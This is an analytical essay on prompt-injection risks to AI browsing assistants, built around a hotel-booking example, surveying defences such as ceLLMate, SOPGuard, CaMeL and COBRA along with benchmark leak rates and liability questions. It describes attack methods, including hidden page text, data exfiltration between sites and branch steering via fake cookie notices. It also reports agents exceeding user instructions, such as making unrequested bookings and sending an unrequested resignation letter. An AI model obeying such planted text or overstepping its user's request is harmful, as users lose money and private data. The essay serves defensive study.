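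Anthropic advises users of Claude in Chrome to stay close, or consider returning to manual approval, when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. Automatic review could handle requests to open pages and scroll, so that users see prompts only for the few steps that commit them to something. A user who asked for a shortlist has good reason to stop at a request for payment, even at the end of a long task. But if they asked the assistant to book the best of three hotels, they would expect that request and could approve the booking agent's choice even after reading the request in full.

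## Limiting what the assistant can reach and do

Training, filters and confirmation prompts all depend on a model or a person detecting a problem. Other safeguards limit which of the assistant's actions software will carry out, so they can work even after a page has misled the model. The simplest remove a tool or a login, and the most elaborate make the assistant commit to a plan before it reads any page. All of them prevent some tasks that users want the assistant to do.

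### Taking away tools, logins and sites

The simplest safeguard is to give the model only the tools needed for the request. Writing a summary doesn't require a tool that submits forms, the kind of tool that let a planted instruction send a conversation out of Mozilla's Tabstack.

Taking away a tool isn't enough if the agent can get the same result another way. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes trying to keep an agent off Hacker News by blocking its command for going there directly. The agent could still search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result. Both methods end in a request to the Hacker News server, so blocking that request would have stopped both.

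Browsing while logged out leaves the assistant its tools but removes its access to the user's accounts. The browser starts without the user's cookies, so an assistant reading the hotel page would find no saved card and no open mailbox. It could still leak whatever the user typed into the conversation, such as the travel dates. It also couldn't save a hotel to the user's shortlist or change an existing booking. Meng and colleagues point out that most benchmarks use read-only tasks that need no login, so benchmark results are little help in judging how much people would miss being logged in.

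A browser can also block the assistant from some sites, or ask the user before the assistant opens them. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that Gemini needs the user's confirmation before it goes to sensitive sites, such as banking or medical records sites. Ordinary software checks the address against a list, so text on a page can't override this check. But the list may well leave out a travel site where the user has saved a card.

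### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these choices into a design rule. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

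The rule draws on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also includes changing things, so it covers an unwanted booking or an emptied inbox.

Meta works through three invented agents, each of which gives up a different property.

| Agent | What it gives up | How |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Acting freely | A person confirms every action, and the agent opens only addresses that trusted sources returned |
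| Web research assistant | Private data | It uses an isolated browser with no logins and gets little personal information beyond the request |
| Internal coding agent | Untrusted input | Software filters what it reads according to who wrote it |

The hotel user's assistant has all three properties, since it reads listings written by strangers, works in an account with a saved card, and can make bookings. Meta's solution for the travel assistant is a confirmation prompt, though Meta also says that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

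Another option is to split the task between two sessions. The first reads the hotel pages without access to any accounts. The second starts with an empty context window, receives only the name of the chosen hotel, and makes the booking. Instructions on the hotel pages therefore never reach the session that can spend money, though the name passed on may still be the wrong one. Meta also allows an agent's permissions to change within a session. For example, an agent can browse the internet first, then permanently lose outside communication before it gains access to internal systems.

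Meta gives no test results for the rule and says that following it does not protect against less severe effects of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer.

### Limiting the sites one task may touch

Many useful tasks involve several sites, so an agent can't always be confined to one. Google's Agent Origin Sets, which Parker announced on 8 December 2025, instead limit each task to the sites it needs. The design keeps one list of read-only origins, whose pages Gemini may read, and another of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a user wants the ingredients of a recipe added to a shopping basket, the recipe site can be read-only and the shop read-writable. If an advertisement on the recipe page comes from an origin on neither list, the browser doesn't show it to the model.

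When Gemini proposes a new site, a separate function checks whether the site is relevant to the user's task. This function never sees the content of web pages, so a page can't give it instructions directly. If a page tries to redirect the browser, the new site goes through a similar check. Chrome also allows web addresses written by the model only if they are known public ones, much as OpenAI's link check does.

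The hotel user asked for a shortlist, so this function should accept the travel site and reject the mailbox, which would prevent the assistant from fetching the emailed code. But opening the mailbox would look relevant if the user had asked for a booking. The lists also don't separate the hotel's description from the booking form, because both are on the travel site. Chrome relies on other defenses for that, including a confirmation before payment and a second model that can veto actions unrelated to the user's goal.

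The first version Google released was simpler and tracked only the read-writable list. That fits what Roesner and Kohlbrenner saw in early 2026, when Gemini in Chrome could still read a frame from another site. Google promises to reduce "unnecessary friction", but its announcement doesn't report attack success rates or how many tasks the limits interrupt. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who demonstrate a breach of the boundaries.

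#### How often agents carry data between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem such limits are meant to solve. Its benchmark, SOPBench, has ten kinds of imitation page with private data, such as bank, airline and pharmacy pages, and five kinds of page where an attacker might plant text, such as Reddit threads and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first did an ordinary task that involved private data on one page, then did a second ordinary task on a page from a different site. That page contained an instruction to write the private data there. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

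The researchers tested commercial browsers by hand, running each of the 50 page combinations three times. In total, ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet leaked it in 92 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had resisted the simple injections that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried a few months earlier. In SOPBench, the researchers wrote each injection to look like a natural part of its page, such as a note about how to handle a GitHub issue.

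Leak rates varied greatly with the kind of page. With GPT-5.4, the open-source browser BrowserOS leaked data in about 20 percent of runs on Reddit pages and in nearly all runs on Google Forms. A form normally asks for information, so a request for private data looks less out of place there. The Reddit figure rose to about 54 percent when a program automatically refined the injections.

BrowserOS also leaked data without any attacker. The researchers put a private page in a frame inside another site's page and asked the agent to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box. It copied the private data into the box every time. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the same kinds of pages one after the other, with no planted text.

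#### Labelling data by its source

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent summarises or calculates something, the result inherits the labels of the data used. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin and asks the user to approve the step if they differ.

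This reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to zero. Tasks took 2.07 to 5.79 percent longer, and the agent completed about as many as before. The remaining drawback is that users get an extra prompt when they do want to move data, such as sending a delivery address from a shop to a friend on Discord.

SOPGuard still relies on the agent's model to identify which earlier data a summary used, and therefore which labels the summary should inherit. Attaching the label of every site visited so far would be a cruder rule and would cause many false alarms. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the agent's answers overlapped with those of human annotators by at least 95.5 percent on average. The result of zero also depends on users rejecting the transfers that SOPGuard flags, and Yan's participants often failed to reject unrequested actions.

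In the hotel example, SOPGuard should interrupt the assistant when it tries to type the emailed code into the travel site. It would not interrupt a booking that needed no code, because all the data would stay on one site.

### Letting websites set the rules

Letting an assistant make a shortlist but not a booking requires a rule about actions within a site. Such rules are hard to write for an agent that clicks and types, because a click at the same point on the screen can open a photograph on one page and confirm a payment on the next.

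ceLLMate, the system that Meng and colleagues built as a Chrome extension, checks the requests that the browser sends as a result of those clicks. A request to place an order looks the same to the website whichever button caused it. Each website would publish an "agent sitemap", a list that matches its requests to plain descriptions such as "view cart" or "place order". The site, or another trusted party, would also write rules that allow, forbid or limit these actions. One example allows a purchase only up to a set amount. A count can be added so that the agent doesn't get around a $50 limit by buying two baskets at $49.

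Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and picks the smallest set of rules that would allow the task. The model sees no web pages at this stage, and the user can review its choice. The extension then blocks every request the rules don't permit, including requests to unrelated sites.

To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They wrote scripts for 12 attacks, such as deleting a project or creating an access key, on the code-sharing site GitLab. The user's task was only to comment on a reported problem, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks.

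Picking the rules was less reliable. Across shopping, travel and code-sharing tasks, the three models tested chose the right set of rules for 94 to 100 percent of tasks. For 32 shopping tasks that also needed a value such as a spending limit, they got both the rules and the value right in 81 to 97 percent. Picking too few rules makes the task fail, and picking too many gives the agent more freedom than it needs. ceLLMate also refuses vague requests, such as "Purchase a coffee maker", which gets no permissions because it doesn't name a shop.

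The checks made a series of page visits 7 to 15 percent slower, depending on the length of the sitemap. The greater burden is on websites, which would have to write the sitemaps and keep them current. The researchers compare this to writing documentation, and made a sitemap for GitLab by hand that covers 51 functions. On a site without a sitemap, the agent has only its existing protections.

If the travel site took part, the shortlist task would come with permission to view and save hotels but not to reserve a room. The browser would block the reservation even if the assistant pressed the button. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't prevent the misuse of a permitted action. For example, an agent allowed to comment on GitLab can post whatever comment an attacker wants. The travel assistant could likewise save the booking agent's hotel to the shortlist.

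### Fixing the plan before reading any page

An ordinary agent chooses each step with any planted text already in its context window. Other designs plan the steps before reading untrusted content. Willison proposed the basic version, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it as a privileged planner that has the tools but never sees untrusted content, and a quarantined model that reads that content but has no tools and can only answer questions about it.

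CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, develops this into a full plan written as a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, then runs the program line by line. Suppose the hotel user asks for the best of three hotels to go on a shortlist. The planner, which has seen only that request, might write the following:

1. Get the pages of the three hotels.
2. For each hotel, ask the quarantined model whether the rooms are quiet (yes or no) and what two nights with breakfast cost (a number).
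3. Discard any hotel above the user's price limit.
4. Save the cheapest quiet hotel to the shortlist.

The booking agent's hidden text reaches the quarantined model in the second step. That model can't open the mailbox or the payment page, and no line of the program opens them, so the hidden text can affect only the model's answers.

CaMeL also tags each value with where it came from. The interpreter sets these tags, so the quarantined model can't remove them. A rule could allow email only to addresses that the user supplied, which would stop the assistant from copying the booking agent into the message to the friend. The same kind of rule wouldn't work for choosing the hotel, because every fact about the hotels comes from the travel site, and without those facts the assistant would have nothing to compare.

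#### What it costs to plan blind

This approach works best with tools with a clear meaning, such as "send email". Web pages are harder because the planner has to prepare for cookie notices, pop-ups and layouts it can't see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for each situation it could foresee. While the program runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter takes the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in an earlier test of CaMeL with clearly defined tools. Around half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

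The researchers report keeping up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working in the normal way, had completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks within a limit of 15 steps. With the plan fixed in advance, the system completed 62 of those tasks in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28 percent) on a single attempt. A user normally gets one attempt, so in practice the system fails at about seven in ten of the tasks that the unprotected model could do. Stronger planners did better, so the loss may be smaller with newer models.

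#### Plans made of website functions

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that web agents should by default fix their plan in advance, but shouldn't build it from clicks. In their proposal, compile-and-execute, each website offers a complete set of functions with known effects, such as "search hotels" or "save to shortlist". A model called the compiler writes a program from these functions before it sees any of the site's content. If the program needs to interpret text, it can call a quarantined model, which must answer in a predefined format.

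To estimate how many tasks would fit, six people sorted the 860 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites. They judged that 699 tasks (81 percent) needed no language model once the program was written. The other 161 needed one to interpret content, for instance to identify dissatisfied customers from their reviews. No task required the agent to make a new plan after reading a page. The share needing a model varied widely by site. On Wikipedia, 21 of the 23 tasks needed one to read the text, compared with 19 of 204 on GitLab.

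These are judgements about what would be possible, since the researchers didn't run an agent. They also assumed that every site offers a complete set of functions, which few do. WebArena's discussion forum has 16 functions, enough for only a third of its 129 tasks. Developers can write the missing ones, but must repair them whenever the site changes. If a model writes them after looking at the live site, a planted comment could corrupt a function that many later tasks rely on.

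A fixed program also handles unexpected problems badly. If the user misspells "furniture", the program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, where an ordinary agent would notice and try again. Piet and colleagues warn against just handing the task to an ordinary agent when this happens, because planted text could then direct the steps again. The program could instead stop and report the error, or the compiler could write a new program using only an error code and the user's clarification. If an ordinary agent takes over, the user should agree first, and the agent should have fewer powers, such as read-only access.

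Some tasks are incompatible with these limits because they require the assistant to take instructions from other people. Examples are reading a user's email and doing everything requested in it, or completing a permit application whose steps appear only on the council's website. WebArena has no tasks of this kind, so its 100 percent compatibility is little evidence of how common they are in real use.

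### Why a fixed plan can still choose the wrong hotel

Piet and colleagues compare control-flow hijacking to an attacker running their own code inside a program. Outcome manipulation is more like changing a number the program reads, so that the program runs as written but with a false value. Fixing the plan in advance prevents control-flow hijacking because text on a page can't add steps to the plan, but it can't prevent outcome manipulation as long as the assistant has to learn something from the page.

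In the hotel plan, the hidden text may cause the quarantined model to answer "yes" when asked whether the rooms are quiet. The interpreter accepts the answer because it is a yes or a no. The hotel is also the cheapest, so the program saves it to the shortlist. The program takes only steps that the user wanted and sends no private data anywhere. If the user had asked the assistant to book the best hotel, the same false answer would have led to a reservation on a noisy road.

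A plan made of clicks is open to a worse version of this, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They placed a fake cookie notice inside an ad. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the ad and ended up on the attacker's site. The attack made the agent carry out an expected step on the wrong object, without adding any new instruction. In the hotel example, a click meant for "save" could land on "reserve".

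*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that fixing an agent's plan made almost no difference to attacks designed to stay within that plan. Of 74 attacks, 90.5 percent succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8 percent against the agent with a fixed plan.

Their own system, COBRA, combines a fixed plan with checks on outgoing requests like those in ceLLMate. Each branch of the plan has its own list of permitted sites, actions and values, which expires when the branch ends. If the plan needs an important value that no trusted source can supply, such as an account number for a payment, COBRA asks the user for it before starting. It blocked every attack in the researchers' benchmark and kept 97 percent of the agent's normal performance there. On four benchmarks by other groups, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. The strictest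 checks again need a description of each website's functions. Without one, COBRA can only limit which sites the agent contacts. Ilia Shumailov, of AI Sequrity Company, co-wrote the COBRA, ceLLMate and CaMeL computer-use papers, so independent tests would be useful.

COBRA's zero covers only results the user had not authorised. If the user would accept any of three hotels, COBRA permits all three and doesn't check whether the rooms are really quiet.

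The table shows how each design would handle the shortlist task if it worked as intended. The entries are inferred from how each one works, since nobody has tested the designs on this example.

| Safeguard | Could hidden text get the emailed code used? | Could it cause a booking? | Could it favour the wrong hotel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing logged out | No | Not with the saved card | Yes |
| Agent Origin Sets | No, if the mailbox is judged irrelevant | Yes, unless another check stops it | Yes |
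| SOPGuard | Only if the user approves | Yes, if no code is needed | Yes |
| ceLLMate, with the travel site's rules | No | No | Yes |
| Fixed plan made of clicks | No, the plan has no such step | Yes, if a click lands on the wrong button | Yes |
| Fixed plan made of website functions | No | No | Yes |

How much the last column matters depends on how many choices the program leaves to a model's reading of the page. Price, distance and cancellation terms are often separate fields on the travel site, which a program can compare without a model. If a user asks for free cancellation and at most £120 a night, hidden text can't alter those conditions, and requiring free cancellation would exclude the cheap rate that the booking agent wanted to sell. A hotel could still enter a false price, but that would mislead a person as well. Noise is harder to compare because the travel site has no field for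 it, and the only evidence is in guest reviews. The program could ask the quarantined model about each review separately and leave out the hotel's own description, so that the booking agent's text never reaches the model. The agent would then have to post fake reviews, a practice that predates AI assistants.

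## How much autonomy to give a browsing assistant

Every limit that would protect the hotel user also prevents some task the user might want done, so someone has to decide how much the assistant may do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats the level of autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from how capable the model is. They can make a very capable assistant ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task.

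### Five levels, defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues name each level of autonomy after the part that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and works |
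| 4 | Approver | Supplies logins, clears obstacles and approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log and can switch the agent off |

They think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. They also warn that users at level 4 may approve requests without reading them, as most of Anthropic's paid testers apparently did.

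The scale measures supervision and doesn't cover what the agent can access. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run at level 5 without putting anyone's email at risk. Feng and colleagues treat an agent's tools separately from its level, so a developer can make an assistant safer either by lowering its level or by removing a tool.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used public documents to place 30 products on the scale as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants generally worked at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. ChatGPT's agent mode, since withdrawn, ranged from 2 to 4. Users can ask a question or have the assistant act on a website from the same chat window, so they may not realise which requests will have consequences.

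The level can also change from one step of a task to the next. The table below applies the scale to the four uses of a browsing assistant. The placements are inferences from how the products work and do not come from Feng and colleagues.

| Use | Usual level | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 1 | What to ask and whether to believe the answer |
| Drafting messages | 1 or 2 | The wording, the recipients and whether to send |
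| Retrieving links | 5 for each fetch | Nothing, unless the software shows the address |
| Acting in accounts | 4 with confirmation prompts, 5 without | Whether to approve the steps that the assistant asks about |

When a user asks what breakfast costs, they are an operator for the answer but at most an observer of the web request that fetches it. Rating the whole assistant "level 1" would hide the fact that this request leaks the telephone number.

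An attack can also raise an assistant's level of autonomy. The user who asked Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply wanted a collaborator, but the attack led the agent to send a resignation letter without asking for approval. A level of autonomy therefore protects the user only if software outside the model enforces it.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. Adding a tool would mean renewing the certificate, so Google would have had to renew Gemini's when it added auto browse. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then gradually add help until it completed enough of its tasks. This measures how much help the agent needs, but an agent that books hotels well on its own could still obey an instruction hidden in a web page. A certificate for browsing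 assistants would therefore need to include hostile pages in the test.

### An estimate of expected harm

The expected loss from hostile pages is the product of four quantities:

encounters with hostile pages × chance of obeying × chance of completing the attacker's task after obeying × loss per completed attack

Khodayari and colleagues' count of about 8 affected pages per million gives an estimate for the first. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that there are 10 million users, that their assistants each read 1,000 pages a month, and that the assistants obey and complete 1 percent of the planted instructions they encounter.

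| Quantity | Calculation | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 10 million × 1,000 | 10 billion |
| Encounters | 10 billion × 8 per million | 80,000 |
| Completed attacks | 80,000 × 1% | 800 |
| Total loss at $1 each | 800 × $1 | $800 |
| Total loss at $1,000 each | 800 × $1,000 | $800,000 |

A garbled summary that wastes a few minutes might be a $1 loss, and a nonrefundable hotel booking a $1,000 loss. The number of attacks is the same in both cases, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from what the assistant can do.

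On these figures, one user would suffer a completed attack about once in a thousand years. Even at $1,000 per attack, the average cost is 8 cents per user per month. One user can reasonably ignore such odds, but the vendor has to expect that each month 800 people will lose $1,000 each and the rest will lose nothing.

The estimate also allows a rough comparison of safeguards. If users rejected 60 percent of the harmful requests at a confirmation prompt, about the best rate in Yan's study, 320 attacks would still succeed and cost $320,000. With a $50 spending limit, all 800 would succeed, but the total loss would be at most $40,000, even if no user noticed anything. The limit would not protect users from harms that don't involve spending, such as an assistant disclosing a diagnosis.

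Better models can raise or lower the figure. Suppose the 1 percent is the product of a 10 percent chance of obeying the attacker and a 10 percent chance of then finishing the task. A new model that was just as easily misled but always finished the task would raise completed attacks from 800 to 8,000.

### Why the average misleads

The calculation assumes that users come across hostile pages at random. An attacker who picks a victim can instead send an email, which the assistant reads when it processes the inbox. In the invoice fraud of October 2026, the attacker demanded about $88,000. If 1,000 financial controllers had assistants that read such an email, and 1 percent of those emails led to a payment, the attacker would collect about $880,000. That is more than the calculation's 10 million ordinary users would lose in a month at $1,000 per attack. A skilled attacker who has practised on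 the product may do far better than 1 percent.

The average is lower because many of today's injections have fairly harmless aims. The most common template that Khodayari and colleagues found, used in 3,504 of the 15,387 injections, is only a request for random numbers. If the 800 completed attacks had the same mix of aims as all 15,387 injections, fewer than one a month would steal data, and about 80 would promote or praise something. Many of the injections, including all those in HTTP headers, would not reach an assistant that reads only the displayed page.

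A loss closer to $1 than $1,000 is more realistic at present for random encounters on the public web. But the average across all users is nearly useless for judging the risk to a controller's mailbox. Anyone deciding how much autonomy to allow there would do better to consider the worst the assistant could do and whether anyone would gain from making it happen.

The mix of aims may also be changing. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a July report by the security company Check Point, which says its detections of longer malicious injections rose roughly fivefold. Detections are not a count of web pages, and they depend partly on how hard a company looks. If the number of hostile pages did rise fivefold, the example would give 4,000 completed attacks a month instead of 800.

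### Whether browser agents are ready for the public

"Browser agents aren't ready for the public," David Kohlbrenner said when the University of Washington announced its tests of seven agentic browsers. Kohlbrenner meant browsers that hold the user's logins, such as those for email or a bank, and added that they may eventually be ready. Franziska Roesner, who led the work with Kohlbrenner, blamed competitive pressure for the early releases. According to Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*, the researchers considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer because their assistants could do less. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, paid for part of the research, but the ranking follows from what each assistant could do.

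The university's evidence for this verdict was limited, since the team completed an attack on only one browser, Atlas, which no longer exists. Later work supports the verdict better. Zenity took over accounts through Claude in Chrome, and in tests by Wang and colleagues, Atlas and Comet leaked private data in more than half of all runs. Willison wrote in 2025 that he would trust none of these products until security researchers had given them "a very thorough beating". Researchers have since done so, and several products did badly. Little of this evidence applies to an assistant that reads public pages without logins, or to ChatGPT's cloud browser, for which there appear to be no published attack tests.

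#### Gartner's advice to block them

In December 2025 the analyst firm Gartner advised heads of security to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future, according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the risks behind this advice: prompt injection, agents booking the wrong flights, company data going to AI providers' servers, and employees having the browser complete their security training.

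Most of these problems would remain even if no injection ever succeeded, so lowering attack success rates can't fully address Gartner's concerns. Its advice to block AI browsers has become outdated faster than those concerns. When Gartner wrote, a company could block Atlas and Comet by name. Chrome now has a built-in agent and ChatGPT can work through an extension, so the company has to control features inside a browser its staff already use.

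Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 objected that blanket bans rarely last, and suggested assessing the specific AI service behind each browser. A company could then allow summaries of public pages while keeping agents out of its payment system. But these assessments take more skill than a ban, and the company has to repeat them whenever a vendor adds a tool. For a small firm without security staff, a temporary ban may be more realistic.

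#### A flaw that may never go away

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI start from nearly the same premise but give different advice. David C wrote for the centre that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model. The post recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

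Under this rule, an assistant that had read the hotel's listing would have no more power than the booking agent who wrote it. It couldn't open the user's mailbox or charge the saved card. It also couldn't complete a booking the user wanted, at least in the same session. The rule is easy to apply but very restrictive, because almost every page is written by someone the user wouldn't trust with a credit card.

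David C fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. Websites adopted databases before most developers had dealt with the flaw, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

Two weeks after that post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security. People still use email despite scams, so a permanent risk doesn't necessarily rule out a product. But wording that works on one copy of a model will often work on the others, while a scammer has to persuade each victim separately. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, an OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the company's latest security update had measurably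 reduced successful attacks. OpenAI has since published attack success rates for newer models, which makes its case easier to judge.

The disagreement is therefore about how much remaining risk is acceptable, which depends on the task. A wrong entry on a shortlist is tolerable, but few companies would accept even a small chance that a stranger could direct their payments.

#### The case that the problem is nearly solved

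The Decoder wrote that Claude Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, after every attack in Anthropic's browser test failed against it in auto mode.

But even on generous assumptions, that zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, more than double the rate assumed in the estimate above. At 2.3 percent, the 80,000 monthly encounters would lead to 1,840 completed attacks. The test therefore can't show whether the problem is solved or worse than in the example. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code also got past auto mode.

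The optimistic reading is more convincing for crude text on public pages, which is most of what researchers have found there. A person who uses a well-protected assistant to compare hotels, and who could lose $100 at worst, can reasonably treat the problem as small. The reading is less convincing for anyone an attacker has reason to target, or for products with weaker safeguards. It also leaves out slanted answers, because a test that counts hijacked actions would not count a recommendation for the wrong hotel.

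### What the security agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, in a passage that TinyFish quotes on its website. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026) summarises the main limits, which are to give agents only low-risk tasks and no broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. An organisation can then extend an agent's work step by step.

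The guidance also raises the question of whether a repetitive task needs an agent. An organisation might do better to simplify the process or drop it. For example, if staff want an assistant to copy figures from one internal website to another every week, connecting the systems directly would avoid exposing a language model to either page.

The emphasis on reversibility fits browsing well, because some of the four uses are much easier to undo than others. But the agencies wrote for organisations, which can set limits for their staff, while the hotel user has to rely on the vendor's settings.

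### What people give up by restricting an agent

Google's testers used auto browse to schedule appointments and fill in tedious forms, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Voorhees, who runs a website, spends part of every week logging in to other sites to look up analytics and sponsor bookings. Voorhees found it "fantastic" when ChatGPT's cloud browser did this, but it often failed. Some sites blocked the login, and the browser sometimes froze when it asked Voorhees to take over.

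These accounts come from a vendor and a reviewer, and they don't establish how much time an average user saves. But at $15 an hour, saving about 20 seconds would offset the estimated average loss of 8 cents. The case for restricting ordinary users therefore has to rest on the rare large losses, or on the chance that attacks will become more common.

Many tasks lose little under tight limits. Some of OpenAI's examples for its cloud browser need no login, such as finding flights and checking whether a restaurant has a table. Others require one, such as comparing tariffs in the user's own electricity account and reconciling invoices in accounting software. In another example, the assistant finds an appointment at a US vehicle licensing office and prepares the booking for the user to approve. Searching and filling in the form are probably most of the work, so the user can keep the final decision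 and spend only a few seconds on it.

Restrictions reduce an assistant's usefulness more when the task has no single final step. Someone who wants 200 customer records updated overnight gains little from an assistant that stops for approval at each one. An organisation could instead limit the assistant to that one system, keep a backup, and have a person check a sample in the morning.

### What the products allow by default

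Individuals can usually decide for themselves whether to use an agent, while in organisations an administrator often has to switch it on first. OpenAI's withdrawn agent mode was off by default for enterprise customers, according to its help page, *ChatGPT agent*. Their administrators could allow it for certain roles and have particular websites blocked, while individual subscribers could start it from a menu. Google Cloud likewise has administrators turn on auto browse through a policy for eligible Workspace customers.

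In the consumer version of Chrome, the user can turn off a setting called "Let Gemini browse for you". If it is on, Gemini's permission to sign in to a site remains after the task ends, until the user removes it in the password manager. ChatGPT's cloud browser also keeps its logins. Over several months, an assistant can therefore accumulate more access than the user ever decided to give it.

In *Codex Chrome extension*, OpenAI advises developers to use the extension for sites that need their existing logins and the app's own browser for public pages. The same habit would help other users. The hotel user, for example, could have the assistant compare hotels without any logins, then book the chosen one themselves in an ordinary browser.

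### Who pays when an agent goes wrong

Google tells users of auto browse that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens now also hold customers liable for what AI agents do with their accounts. *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that the agent itself can't be held responsible under existing US law.

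Terms like these may not settle who bears the loss. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) calls the legal protection for consumers murky. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers.

Banks have some grounds for refusing refunds, because the customer chose the assistant and gave it access, and the bank had no say in either. Refunding every unwanted purchase by an agent would also invite false claims. But the customer can't inspect the model, see hidden text on a page, or add a filter. The vendor can do all three, but has less reason to spend money on them if someone else bears the loss. It might be fairer to treat a user who gave careless instructions differently from one whose assistant followed a stranger's instructions.

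Few of the parties have the evidence needed to make that distinction. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that speakers discussed this problem at a banking conference in November. Websites often can't tell whom an agent represents. Stojan cites a finding by the security vendor Arkose Labs that 97.7 percent of the agent sessions it considered legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it acted for. In a separate Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, only 26 percent were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

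The hotel user would have somewhat better evidence if the assistant were Gemini in Chrome. Google says users can review their chats in their account activity, and Chrome's history marks the sites that Gemini visited. Together, these records could show that the user asked for a shortlist and that Gemini was on the travel site that day. They might not show the white text that caused the booking, and the booking agent could delete that text the next morning.
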